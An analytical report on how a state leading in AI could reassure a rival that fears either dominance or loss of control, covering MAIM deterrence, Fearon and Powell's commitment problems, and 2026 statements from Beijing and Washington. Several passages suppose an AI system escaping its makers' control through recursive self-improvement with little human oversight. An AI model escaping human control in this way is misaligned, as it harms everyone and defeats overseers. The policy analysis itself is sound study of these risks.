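# Assurances for a rival that fears AI dominance and for one that fears loss of control

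## The two fears, and what an assurance has to do

In the study of international conflict, an assurance is a promise or act by which one state tries to convince another that it will not be harmed if it holds back. Strategists developed most of the theory with nuclear weapons and contested borders in mind. A small recent literature applies it to artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important fields. If one state comes close to building such a system, others may decide they have to stop it while they still can.

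Sabotage or attack of this sort, carried out now to stop another state from becoming stronger later, is called preventive action. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the risk may rise as soon as other governments see American AI development as a severe enough threat, whatever the technology would really deliver. This report calls the state whose project causes the fear the leader, and the state that fears the project and may act against it the rival. Most authors treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the logic also holds if the two swap places, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

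A leader that wants its rival to hold back can both threaten retaliation and offer assurances. Which assurances help depends on what the rival fears. A rival that expects the leader's AI system to escape its makers' control will want evidence about safety, but that evidence is irrelevant to a rival that expects the leader to keep control and use the system against it.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

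In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a man who says "One more step and I shoot." The threat can stop the other man only because it also implies "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, he expects to be shot whether or not he stops, so he has no choice to make. Schelling thought that Western governments tended to forget the assurance because their threats mostly asked an opponent to stay where he was, and such threats convey it without anyone having to spell it out.

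Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, turns the point into a quantity. The deterrent value of a threatened punishment is proportional to the probability that it follows a provocation, minus the probability that it comes anyway. Suppose a rival believes that the leader would ruin it with probability 0.9 if it sabotaged the leader's project, and with probability 0.8 if it did nothing. The difference is 0.1, so a nearly certain punishment deters almost nothing. A leader whose threat carries a probability of only 0.6, but whom the rival expects to do the same harm unprovoked with probability 0.1, has a difference of 0.5 to work with. (The figures are invented; the subtraction is Myerson's.)

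A threat can also backfire. Schelling observes that an enemy who expects to be attacked regardless has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. A rival that is sure it will be subjugated once the leader's AI matures is in that position. More threats of retaliation do little to deter it, because it already expects the worst if it waits.

The leader and the rival threaten each other, and each threat needs its own assurance. The rival threatens to sabotage the leader's project, and the leader has to believe that the sabotage will stop if it slows down. Schelling explains that this is awkward when the demand is to undo something already under way, because whoever tells an opponent to move back a mile must also convince him that no demand for a second mile will follow. The leader threatens to punish sabotage, and the rival has to believe that it won't be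 ruined if it leaves the project alone. This second assurance is probably harder to make credible. Myerson argues that strong states have trouble making their restraint credible, just as weak states do with their threats, and a leader on the way to superintelligence would be stronger than any state before it. For the same reason, promises are less credible when one side expects its power to grow.

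Domestic politics is also an obstacle to giving assurances. Myerson says voters tend to reward leaders for showing resolve and to see assurances to an adversary as weakness. He thinks this may be because people trust their own government and easily overlook that the adversary does not. Patell and Guest answer the charge that reassurance is a concession by arguing that it serves the United States, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it had a good chance of winning.

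### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of this discussion started in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argued that if one great power made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, the others would disable the project. They would perhaps begin with covert operations to spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) and, if necessary, physically damage data centres. Each power would expect this of the others, so none would dare to make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

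Despite the similar names, Mutual Assured Destruction rested on retaliation after a nuclear strike, whereas MAIM calls for sabotage before the feared system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. They argue that the prospect of sabotage deters by itself, and that today's projects are vulnerable to it because data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

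Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons a state would act. Other states' survival is in danger if the leader loses control of its system, and also if it keeps control and the system is powerful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes the idea that states should hurry to build such systems first, identifies the same two incentives behind MAIM and notes that they fit a world in which states put their own survival and security first.

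Critics have disputed nearly every link in this chain. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to strike, and argues that a leading state that reached superintelligence before the attack could simply prevent it. He fears that two powers watching each other under such a doctrine would be permanently tempted to start a war on doubtful evidence. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is that a state that cannot see well into its competitor's laboratories may miss the advance that matters, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

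Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. A state that has poor information and fears a sudden breakthrough will be tempted to strike early. Agreed escalation ladders and means of verification (ways for one state to check that another is keeping its promise) should make that less likely. The reply is fair, but it does not answer Mazarr's first point, which is about whether the means exist at all.

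Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. He gives about a 70% chance that China comes to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence, 60% that China then acts and delays the American project by at least six months, and 60% that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that the last step affects the second, since China will be more hesitant if it expects the United States to escalate. But assurances can be useful even to a leader who doubts that MAIM is a stable system, because a frightened rival might still consider sabotage. Delaney's list of what it might try begins with cyberattacks, which are much less drastic than the missile strikes that critics find implausible.

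### Two predictions about one project

Mazarr writes that if the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear that the other will subjugate it, or that the system will get loose and endanger humanity, depending on what it predicts will happen.

A rival that fears loss of control expects the leader's AI to escape its makers and harm everyone, including the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja describe one way this could happen, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors at machine speed, with very little human oversight. This fear doesn't depend on the leader's intentions. A well-meaning leader could also lose control, and for that reason, Hendrycks and Khoja say, even the leader's allies would have cause for alarm.

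A rival that fears dominance expects the leader to keep control of its AI and use it to subjugate the rival. This fear rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on other states and keep doing so. Patell and Guest call the extreme use of such a lead "trampling", by which they mean ending another country's survival as a state. Automated research might go out of control, but if it stayed under control, it might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Talk in leading countries does not calm the fear of dominance. President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", as Andreas Kluth quotes him in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

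The two predictions cannot both come true, since a system that has escaped its makers cannot serve them. But a government can assign some probability to each, and much of the disagreement over assurances comes from treating this mix of fears as general distrust.

It is still unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Patell and Guest doubt it, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argue that as long as nuclear deterrence lasts, even a technologically very powerful state is limited in what it can force on others. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues instead that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth,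 so a state with a lead might build enough of it, fast enough, to make a disarming first strike realistic. The rival's estimate also depends on what the leader would lose by winning. Delaney argues that a leader may be almost certain to win and still lose trade or risk losing cities to a few surviving warheads. Only an "overwhelming" advantage would let it dominate with almost no losses.

### The rival's decision in numbers

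A simple expression helps to keep the two fears apart. It is an illustration, and none of the authors named here uses it. Let q be the chance that the leader loses control of its AI, and C the rival's loss if that happens. Let h be the chance that a leader which has kept control turns on the rival, and D the rival's loss in that case. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then:

q × C + (1 − q) × h × D

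The first term represents fear of loss of control, and the rest represents fear of dominance. The factor (1 − q) appears because a leader can dominate only with a system it still controls. K is the loss the rival expects from acting now, including losses from retaliation. The rival acts when its expected loss from waiting is greater than K.

Take q = 0.3, C = 100, h = 0.4, D = 80 and K = 30, on a scale where 100 is the worst the rival can suffer. Loss of control contributes 0.3 × 100 = 30 and dominance contributes 0.7 × 0.4 × 80 = 22.4. The sum, 52.4, exceeds K, so the rival acts. Setting D below C assumes that a subjugated country has lost less than one caught in a general catastrophe. Some would reject that assumption. Delaney suggests that a takeover by an uncontrolled AI would be no better for China than American supremacy, which leaves open that the two are equally bad. If they are,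 D = 100 and the sum is 58.

The number h combines several doubts. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure of: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would want to use it for trampling. If the rival gives the first two together a probability of 0.8 and the third 0.5, h is 0.4. Even if the leader can do nothing about the first two, it can still try to lower the rival's probability for the third.

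Threats of retaliation raise K, and so does making data centres harder to hit. This resilience is central to Mazarr's proposal and to a related one in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Assurances each change a different number on the other side of the comparison.

| What the leader offers | Number it should lower | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verified safety practices | q | The rival can check that the leader tests and contains its systems |
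| Shared oversight and incident channels | q, and C if a warning comes in time | Others can object to a dangerous step, or prepare for an accident |
| Signals of restraint | h | The rival revises its view of what the leader wants |
| Devices that bind the leader after it has won | h | The leader gives up the means of turning on the rival |
| Caps on compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI) or on capabilities | q and D | A weaker system is easier to control and does less damage in hostile hands |
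| Benefit-sharing: part of the income, access or technology from advanced AI | D | A rival with a share it cannot lose has less at stake |

In the example, reducing q or h alone is not enough to stop the rival from acting. Cutting q from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the expected loss to 38.8, and even perfect safety, with q at zero, leaves it at 32. Cutting only h, from 0.4 to 0.1, lowers it to 35.6. Making both cuts lowers it to 17.2, and the rival waits. Other starting values would give different results. In some cases, a lower q would leave the rival worse off, because a leader that keeps control would be more dangerous to it than one that loses control.

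The expression leaves out the possibility that the project fails harmlessly. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for an attempt that never reaches superintelligence, and many governments may think this the most likely outcome. If the rival gives harmless failure a probability of one half, its expected loss from waiting falls by half, to 26.2, and it holds back without any assurance from the leader. Any probability above about 43% is enough for the rival to hold back, but only for as long as it believes that estimate.

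The rival's own AI is also missing. Delaney thinks China may expect to follow closely behind, perhaps with stolen models, in which case the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate and h falls on its own. But he adds that China has less compute and might not keep up even with the same models. Patell and Guest mention a milder version, in which the rival expects to catch up eventually, so an assurance has to last only until then. A second advanced project also creates a second chance of losing control, which would matter as much to the leader's calculation as to the rival's.

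The expression also doesn't account for sabotage that only partly works. In the expression, incurring K removes the danger, but Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. A rival that gains six months incurs K and then faces much the same choice again, against a leader that has meanwhile hardened its data centres and has less reason to offer it anything.

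## How to tell which fear a rival holds

The leader can only infer the rival's estimates of q, the chance that the leader loses control of its AI, and h, the chance that a leader still in control turns on the rival. The rival's requests are a good place to start, since states tend to ask for what would help them. A rival that fears loss of control would want test results, warning of accidents and perhaps its own inspectors in the leader's laboratories. A rival that fears dominance would want chips, access to the technology, or limits that bind the leader alone. A request for a general pause fits both fears, because a pause makes accidents less likely and stops the lead from growing.

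If the rival slows its own project, that is stronger evidence that it fears loss of control, because it gives up ground. A government that expects advanced AI to escape its makers' control should worry about its own systems too. If the rival doesn't slow down, that is only weak evidence that it lacks this fear. It may think AI very dangerous and press on anyway, because it expects others to get there first or because its own models are still too limited to do much harm.

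Which agency is speaking also matters. An intelligence service's job is to find foreign enemies, so it will tend to see AI as a foreign threat. A regulator that licenses AI products at home sees more malfunctions. The leader should care most about the agencies that would have a say in whether to sabotage its project.

### Would proof of control calm the rival?

The clearest test is how the rival would react if the leader could prove that its system does exactly what its owner tells it to do. A rival that fears loss of control would be greatly reassured, while one that fears dominance would be alarmed, because the proof would confirm that the leader has a working weapon.

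Using the expression and losses from the previous section (C = 100, D = 80, K = 30), a rival that puts q at 0.4 and h at 0.1 has an expected loss from waiting of 44.8. Proof of control sets q to zero and cuts that loss to 8, which is below K, so the rival waits. For a rival that puts q at 0.1 and h at 0.5, the same proof lowers the expected loss only from 46 to 40, which is still above K, so that rival acts.

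Proof that the system is reliable can even prompt a rival that fears dominance to act. Without the proof, the rival may doubt that the leader would dare to use the system. If that doubt had kept h at 0.25, the rival's expected loss would have been 28, and it would have waited. By removing the doubt along with the accident risk, the proof raises h to 0.5 and the expected loss to 40, so the rival acts.

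Nobody can offer such a proof for the most advanced systems today. But the leader can ask whether each of the rival's complaints would disappear if the AI obeyed its owner perfectly.

### Why words mislead

The leader often can't learn what a rival fears just by asking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, helps explain why. It asks why states fight when war harms both and some bargain would leave both better off. Part of Fearon's answer is that each government has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. A government that is bluffing will say the same thing as one that is not, so the leader can't tell them apart by talk alone.

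Fearon's argument about strength and resolve also applies to motive. A rival that fears dominance gains by speaking of safety. If it says that it fears the leader's power, it admits weakness and sounds hostile. If it says that the leader's system might kill everyone, it can still demand that the leader slow down, and it has the leader's own worried scientists, many voters and third countries on its side. Conversely, a government that worries mostly about accidents might complain of hegemony if it thought the complaint would get it better chips.

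The leader gains by treating a fear of dominance as a fear of accidents, because a fear of accidents is easier to address. Sharing test results and setting up a hotline would leave its lead intact, and a careful leader would do much of the safety work anyway. Addressing a fear of dominance means giving up some of the lead. So when the rival complains about safety for tactical reasons, the leader has a strong incentive to believe the complaint. Both governments can then sign a safety agreement that hardly changes the rival's decision.

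### A menu of two packages

A choice with consequences is harder to fake than a speech. For example, the leader could offer the rival a choice of two packages. Under the safety package, the rival's inspectors check the leader's tests and containment, which halves q. Under the limits package, the leader gives up part of its lead by selling the rival advanced chips, which halves h but does not make the leader's own system safer. The table gives each rival's expected loss if it waits, for the two rivals above and for the rival in the previous section, which holds both fears. A rival acts if its expected loss is above 30.

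| Rival | No package | Safety package | Limits package | Both packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fears loss of control (q = 0.4, h = 0.1) | 44.8 | 26.4 | 42.4 | 23.2 |
| Mainly fears dominance (q = 0.1, h = 0.5) | 46.0 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| Holds both fears (q = 0.3, h = 0.4) | 52.4 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 28.6 |

The rival's choice of package shows the leader which fear it holds only if taking one package means giving up the other. If the rival can have both, or expects to get the other later, the leader learns nothing, because the rival will take both whatever it fears. When it can have only one, a rival that mainly fears dominance but wants to look worried about accidents has to take the safety package and accept an expected loss of 43 instead of 28. Few governments would accept that much extra loss to keep up a pretence.

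Even a choice of only one package can mislead, because advanced chips are useful for more than easing fear. If they were worth an extra 20 points to the rival that mainly fears loss of control, the limits package would leave it at 22.4, and it would prefer that package to the safety package. A rival driven only by ambition, with no fear, would also choose the chips. Choosing the safety package is therefore better evidence of a fear of loss of control than choosing the limits package is of a fear of dominance. The rival that holds both fears prefers the limits package by one point, although more than half of its original expected loss came from loss of control. If the leader concluded that this rival feared only dominance and gave it only chips, the rival would be left at 41.2 and would act.

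Governments rarely offer each other sets of options like this, and a leader would have trouble convincing anyone that the choice was final. Outsiders can see mostly speeches, essays and budgets.

### Evidence from Beijing

On September 13, 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his list of six risks: political subversion with deepfakes and automated accounts, cheaper and faster cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, monopoly by the countries that lead in AI, strain on social governance, and a change in how armies fight.

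Most of these risks would remain, or grow, if foreign AI obeyed its owners perfectly. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in hacking, and he worries about how well such models find software flaws. His fourth risk is a complaint that certain states use their lead in theory, model design and computing power to restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security. Better control would help mainly with the fifth risk, which includes opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. None of the six risks is that an AI system escapes from its makers.

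Chen's requests suggest the same fear. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research into computing chips and software. Internationally, he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and asks for the open sharing of achievements. He does not ask to inspect anyone's laboratory. Such sharing would weaken a leader's control of the technology, but it would do little for a government worried about a model escaping, since nobody can recall a model once its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public.

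There is also little sign that Beijing is slowing down. In the English translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls security the "baseline requirement" but also wants to mobilise resources nationwide for a leap in China's AI capabilities. China has spent well over $100 billion in recent years to catch up in chips, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. This is weak evidence about what Beijing fears, as it would be for any rival that is behind.

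Chen has been consistent. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports a September 2025 essay in which he accused certain countries of using a first-mover advantage "to establish cyber hegemony". *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (Trivium China, 2026) records that his list of threats to China, published in a party journal in April 2026, included hegemonic coercion and the technology contest between great powers. A complaint that one official keeps repeating, largely to a domestic audience, is unlikely to be a bargaining position invented for one summit.

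There are two reasons not to read too much into Chen's view. First, as head of the intelligence service and the secret police, he would be expected to write about hostile foreigners whatever the rest of the government thought. Second, the threat he describes falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. He fears that existing AI endangers the party's hold on power and China's infrastructure, but he does not predict that a superintelligent America will subjugate China. Still, his ministry would be an obvious candidate to carry out covert sabotage, so its view of the threat matters more here than on most subjects.

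Other parts of the state use different language. One day after Chen's essay appeared in the Cyberspace Administration's own magazine, the agency released a new version of its AI governance framework, in which it named "loss of control" as a core risk (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The framework is guidance and has no legal force. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping asked how humans should live with machines that begin to think (quoted in People's Daily, 2026, *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线*). The Foreign Ministry spoke of "fearmongering" when asked about the American executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development and keep chips from China.

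Outside observers lean towards Chen's version. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will not trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* similarly found that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

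### Evidence from Washington

On the same Sunday, reporters asked President Trump whether AI needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He replied that the United States was leading China. "I want to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, but allowed that the authorities could put guardrails on the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports his view that winning would itself help to address the risks. The next day he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

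Taken at face value, this is almost entirely a fear of dominance. If whoever wins AI wins, then proof that a Chinese superintelligence obeyed Beijing would be terrible news in Washington. The president also refuses to slow the American project, and the same Korea Times report describes an advisory in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, which is a complaint about a shrinking lead. Restrictions on chip sales to China fit the same fear, although a government worried about accidents might also want fewer advanced projects.

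The president has reasons to talk this way. Voters tend to reward resolve, as Myerson observed, and a leading country that admitted to a serious chance of losing control would give its rivals a respectable argument for stopping it. What he privately believes about accidents may therefore differ from what he says, but his words still affect Beijing. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that in March 2026 his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the nation at the forefront of AI would become the preeminent military power. A Chinese analyst estimating h would surely treat that statement as evidence.

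### What scholars say of the motives

Chinese scholars tend to describe a government that wants both progress and safety. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, writes that China aims to seize the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "unchecked development". In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explains why safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. Both pieces appeared in English in official outlets, where an author has some reason to make Beijing sound cautious. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* in Chinese. Weng warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy. Chernobyl was a disaster at a state's own reactor, so an official who took the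 comparison seriously would have to worry about Chinese projects as well as American ones. This is one student's article, but it shows that the fear of loss of control also appears in writing for Chinese readers.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China regards AI as a race and as "a power maximiser".

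Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, said in an article carried by the Korea Times that Washington and Beijing each want to make sure the other cannot establish a technological chokepoint over them. She also asks what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced computing power. That situation is close to a real-life menu test, because Washington would be offering the safety package and withholding the limits package. If Beijing declined to cooperate, its refusal would be some evidence of which fear weighs more, though its wish for chips would make that evidence harder to interpret. Mazarr, whose essay for RAND allows for both predictions in both capitals, is probably closest to the truth.

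Most states that think seriously about superintelligence probably hold both fears, in a proportion that outsiders cannot measure and that perhaps even their own officials could not state. The mix differs between a security ministry and a regulator, and it can change when a new model comes out or a test goes wrong. A leader choosing what to offer is safest planning for the rival in the last row of the table.

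## Why promises about future superintelligence are hard to believe

Even if the leader knew exactly what its rival feared and sincerely meant it no harm, the rival might have good reason to ignore its promises. The promises are about what the leader will do once it is much stronger, when it may have new reasons to break them and nobody may be able to stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have the reason and the power to break it. The problem weakens promises about dominance far more than promises about safety.

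### Why states fight over what they could divide

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 from war and the weaker one 20. Both do better if they agree to split the land 70 to 30, or on any other division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. An imbalance of strength therefore doesn't explain war, because the weaker state can accept less.

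Fearon's question of what keeps states from finding such a division has changed how scholars think about war. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that, in widely used textbooks, the idea of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older picture of states seeking victory. Part of Fearon's answer was that governments hide their strength and resolve. The other main part concerns promises and changes the usual account of preventive war.

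In Fearon's explanation, a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept after a power shift, meaning an expected change in relative strength large enough to change what each side can demand. The rising state has every reason to avoid a war while it is weak and would gladly offer enough concessions to prevent one. But it would have to make most of those concessions in the future, and no court or police force can hold a state to its word. The usual account is that the declining state attacks now because it expects to be attacked later. This leaves unclear why the stronger state would want a later war, which would also be wasteful, and why the rising state doesn't offer enough concessions to prevent war now.

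Fearon illustrates this with the years before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that Russia, as its army grew, would back the Slavic peoples of the Balkans and so endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for safety from attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder Russian policy, so Russia would have pursued one whatever its leaders had intended. He thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

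In this argument, each side already understands the other perfectly, so more information would not have helped. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes a related point about the 1930s. Britain made concessions while it tried to learn Hitler's aims, and went to war after it had become fairly confident of them. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. A leader that reveals its plans may therefore frighten its rival more if those plans would leave the leader able to dictate terms.

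### A worked example

The leader and the rival share something worth 1 in every period, perhaps a mixture of markets, territory and influence. Each counts the next period 0.9 as much as the present one. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize for good, and the war costs each side 0.1 a period. The rival would win now with probability 0.5, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period to it. Next period the leader will become stronger, and it will stay stronger. (The figures are invented; the reasoning is Powell's.)

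To persuade the rival to wait, the leader can give it the whole prize this period, but it can credibly promise only a limited share later. Let p be the rival's chance of winning a fight after the shift. The leader would then win with probability 1 − p, so fighting would be worth 0.9 − p to it. Because the leader will never settle for less than that, the rival can't believe any promise that leaves it more than p + 0.1.

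With these weights on the future, the present period counts for a tenth of the total and all later periods together for nine tenths. The most that waiting can be worth to the rival is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (p + 0.1)

If p falls to 0.3, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 to the rival. That is more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, so it waits. If p falls to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, so it fights. The rival switches from waiting to fighting when p drops below about 0.23.

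The war at p = 0.1 leaves both sides worse off than a permanent even split, which would give each 0.5 a period instead of 0.4. The leader would gladly sign such a deal today, but the rival won't accept it, because after the shift the leader could get 0.8 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.5.

All this assumes the leader will later be as generous as it can credibly promise to be. In Fearon's version, the stronger state makes the demands and leaves the other side just enough to keep it from fighting (here p − 0.1), so peace breaks down much sooner.

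| Rival's chance of winning after the shift | Waiting, if the leader leaves as much as it can credibly promise | Waiting, if the leader takes as much as it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Fighting now is worth 0.40 in every row. A rival that expects a hard bargain later would fight over a drop from 0.5 to 0.4.

Powell reduces the generous case to a comparison between the power shift and the surplus from not fighting. Here peace saves 0.2 a period, 0.1 for each side. With p at 0.1, the leader's expected payoff from fighting rises from 0.4 now to 0.8 next period, which is worth 0.72 today after discounting. The gain of 0.32 exceeds the 0.2 surplus, so bargaining fails. With p at 0.3, the gain is only 0.14, less than the surplus.

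Nobody in the example is malicious. A rival that follows Fearon's reasoning would put h, the chance that a leader still in control turns on it, close to 1 however decent it thinks the leader is, because almost any government uses the bargaining power it has. It might put D, the resulting loss, lower, because a hard bargain is less harmful than subjugation.

### What superintelligence adds

States keep many promises to one another, mostly because they expect to deal with each other again. A government that cheats on a treaty may lose trade, allies or the next negotiation. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show where this breaks down. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than have an open gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other, even if they will meet every day for years, because a dead man can't retaliate. Similarly,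 a decisive strategic advantage would leave the leader with no later punishment to fear if it broke its word.

In the example, the rival's chance of winning would drop to zero. The leader's cost of fighting might also disappear, which would weaken its promises even more, because it was willing to share only to avoid that cost. The leader then could not credibly promise the rival anything for later. Waiting would be worth 0.1 to the rival, all of it from the first period.

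The same arithmetic explains why nuclear weapons matter in this debate. Suppose the rival is sure to lose any war after the shift but can still reduce the leader's payoff from fighting by 0.4 a period. The leader would get 0.6 from fighting, so it can credibly promise to leave the rival 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 to the rival, which holds back even though it knows that it would lose a later war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani claim that nuclear deterrence limits what a technologically superior state can force on others. That limit is also a reason to believe the state's promises. If AI let the leader disarm its rival, both the limit and the reason would disappear.

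Speed matters because the leader can make up for a rival's gradual decline with generous concessions along the way, but has only one period to make up for a sudden one. Hendrycks and Khoja's intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, would be about as sudden as a power shift can be. Delay may also weaken the rival. Powell points out that a state that decides to negotiate gives up the advantage of striking first and gives the other side a chance to use it, which amounts to a power shift. After six months of negotiation, the rival may no longer be able to carry out sabotage.

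A temporary lead can be dangerous too, even though the rival needs an assurance only until it catches up. A leader that expects to lose its lead can't trust the rival to keep a bargain after catching up. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 now and will return to 0.5 next period. Fighting now is worth 0.8 to the leader. The most the rival can credibly offer is everything now and 0.6 afterwards, which is worth 0.64. So the leader would do better to fight before its advantage fades, and a clear-sighted rival would expect that.

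### A promise about safety and a promise about power

When a leader promises to test its models, guard them and stop training if the tests go badly, others can in principle check today whether it is keeping its word. If it breaks the promise, the rival can find out while it can still respond. The leader also has its own reasons to comply, since an AI system that escapes from its makers would be a disaster for them too. The promise does not require a strong state to give up anything it could safely take.

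Racing weakens the leader's own reasons to keep safety promises. Suppose losing control would be a loss of 100 for the leader, and a round of tests lowers the chance of that by 3 percentage points. The tests are worth 3 to the leader, so it will run them without any promise if the delay sets it back by 2. If a competitor is close behind and the delay sets it back by 5, it will skip them. The rival faces the same extra risk, so the tests are worth 6 to the two together and the leader ought to run them, but it has no reason to count the rival's loss. A leader that doesn't believe the danger is real will skip them even when the delay sets it back less. Safety promises therefore have to be verified, which is possible.

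A promise not to dominate is about a choice that the leader will make later, when the rival may no longer be able to object. An inspector can check whether a laboratory ran its tests, but not what a government will demand in five years, and the government itself doesn't know. Its present members may be sincere but lose the next election. The leader would also give up a lot by keeping the promise. In every period of the worked example, it would have to accept half of the prize when it could get 0.8 by fighting.

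The contrast isn't perfect. The leader would have to keep up its safety practices with systems far more capable than today's, and an accident could happen before anybody noticed a lapse. Meanwhile, some preparations for dominance would be visible in advance, such as work on weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Signals of restraint may also persuade the rival that the leader means well today, but they don't solve the part of the problem that remains even when everybody means well.

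### Slowing the shift, shrinking it or bargaining over power

The leader can avoid war in the example by slowing the shift enough. The rival fought when its chance of winning was going to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in a single step. Suppose its chance instead falls in three equal steps, to about 0.37, then 0.23, then 0.1. The leader can offer the rival the whole prize for the first three periods and 0.2 in every period after that. The leader will keep to this plan because at each stage waiting to be strong is worth more to it than fighting. After discounting, the rival gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 from the first three periods and 1.46 from the rest. The total is 4.17, or about 0.42 a period, which is slightly more than it would get by fighting. With only two steps, it would get 0.35 a period, so it would fight.

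The leader can also make the shift smaller. If it holds back its own growth so that the rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.25, waiting is worth 0.415 to the rival, and peace holds. The leader keeps the rest of the prize, about 0.585 a period, which is more than the 0.4 it would get from a war. Fearon notes this incentive for a state to limit its own strength and sees it in the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy, when a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too.

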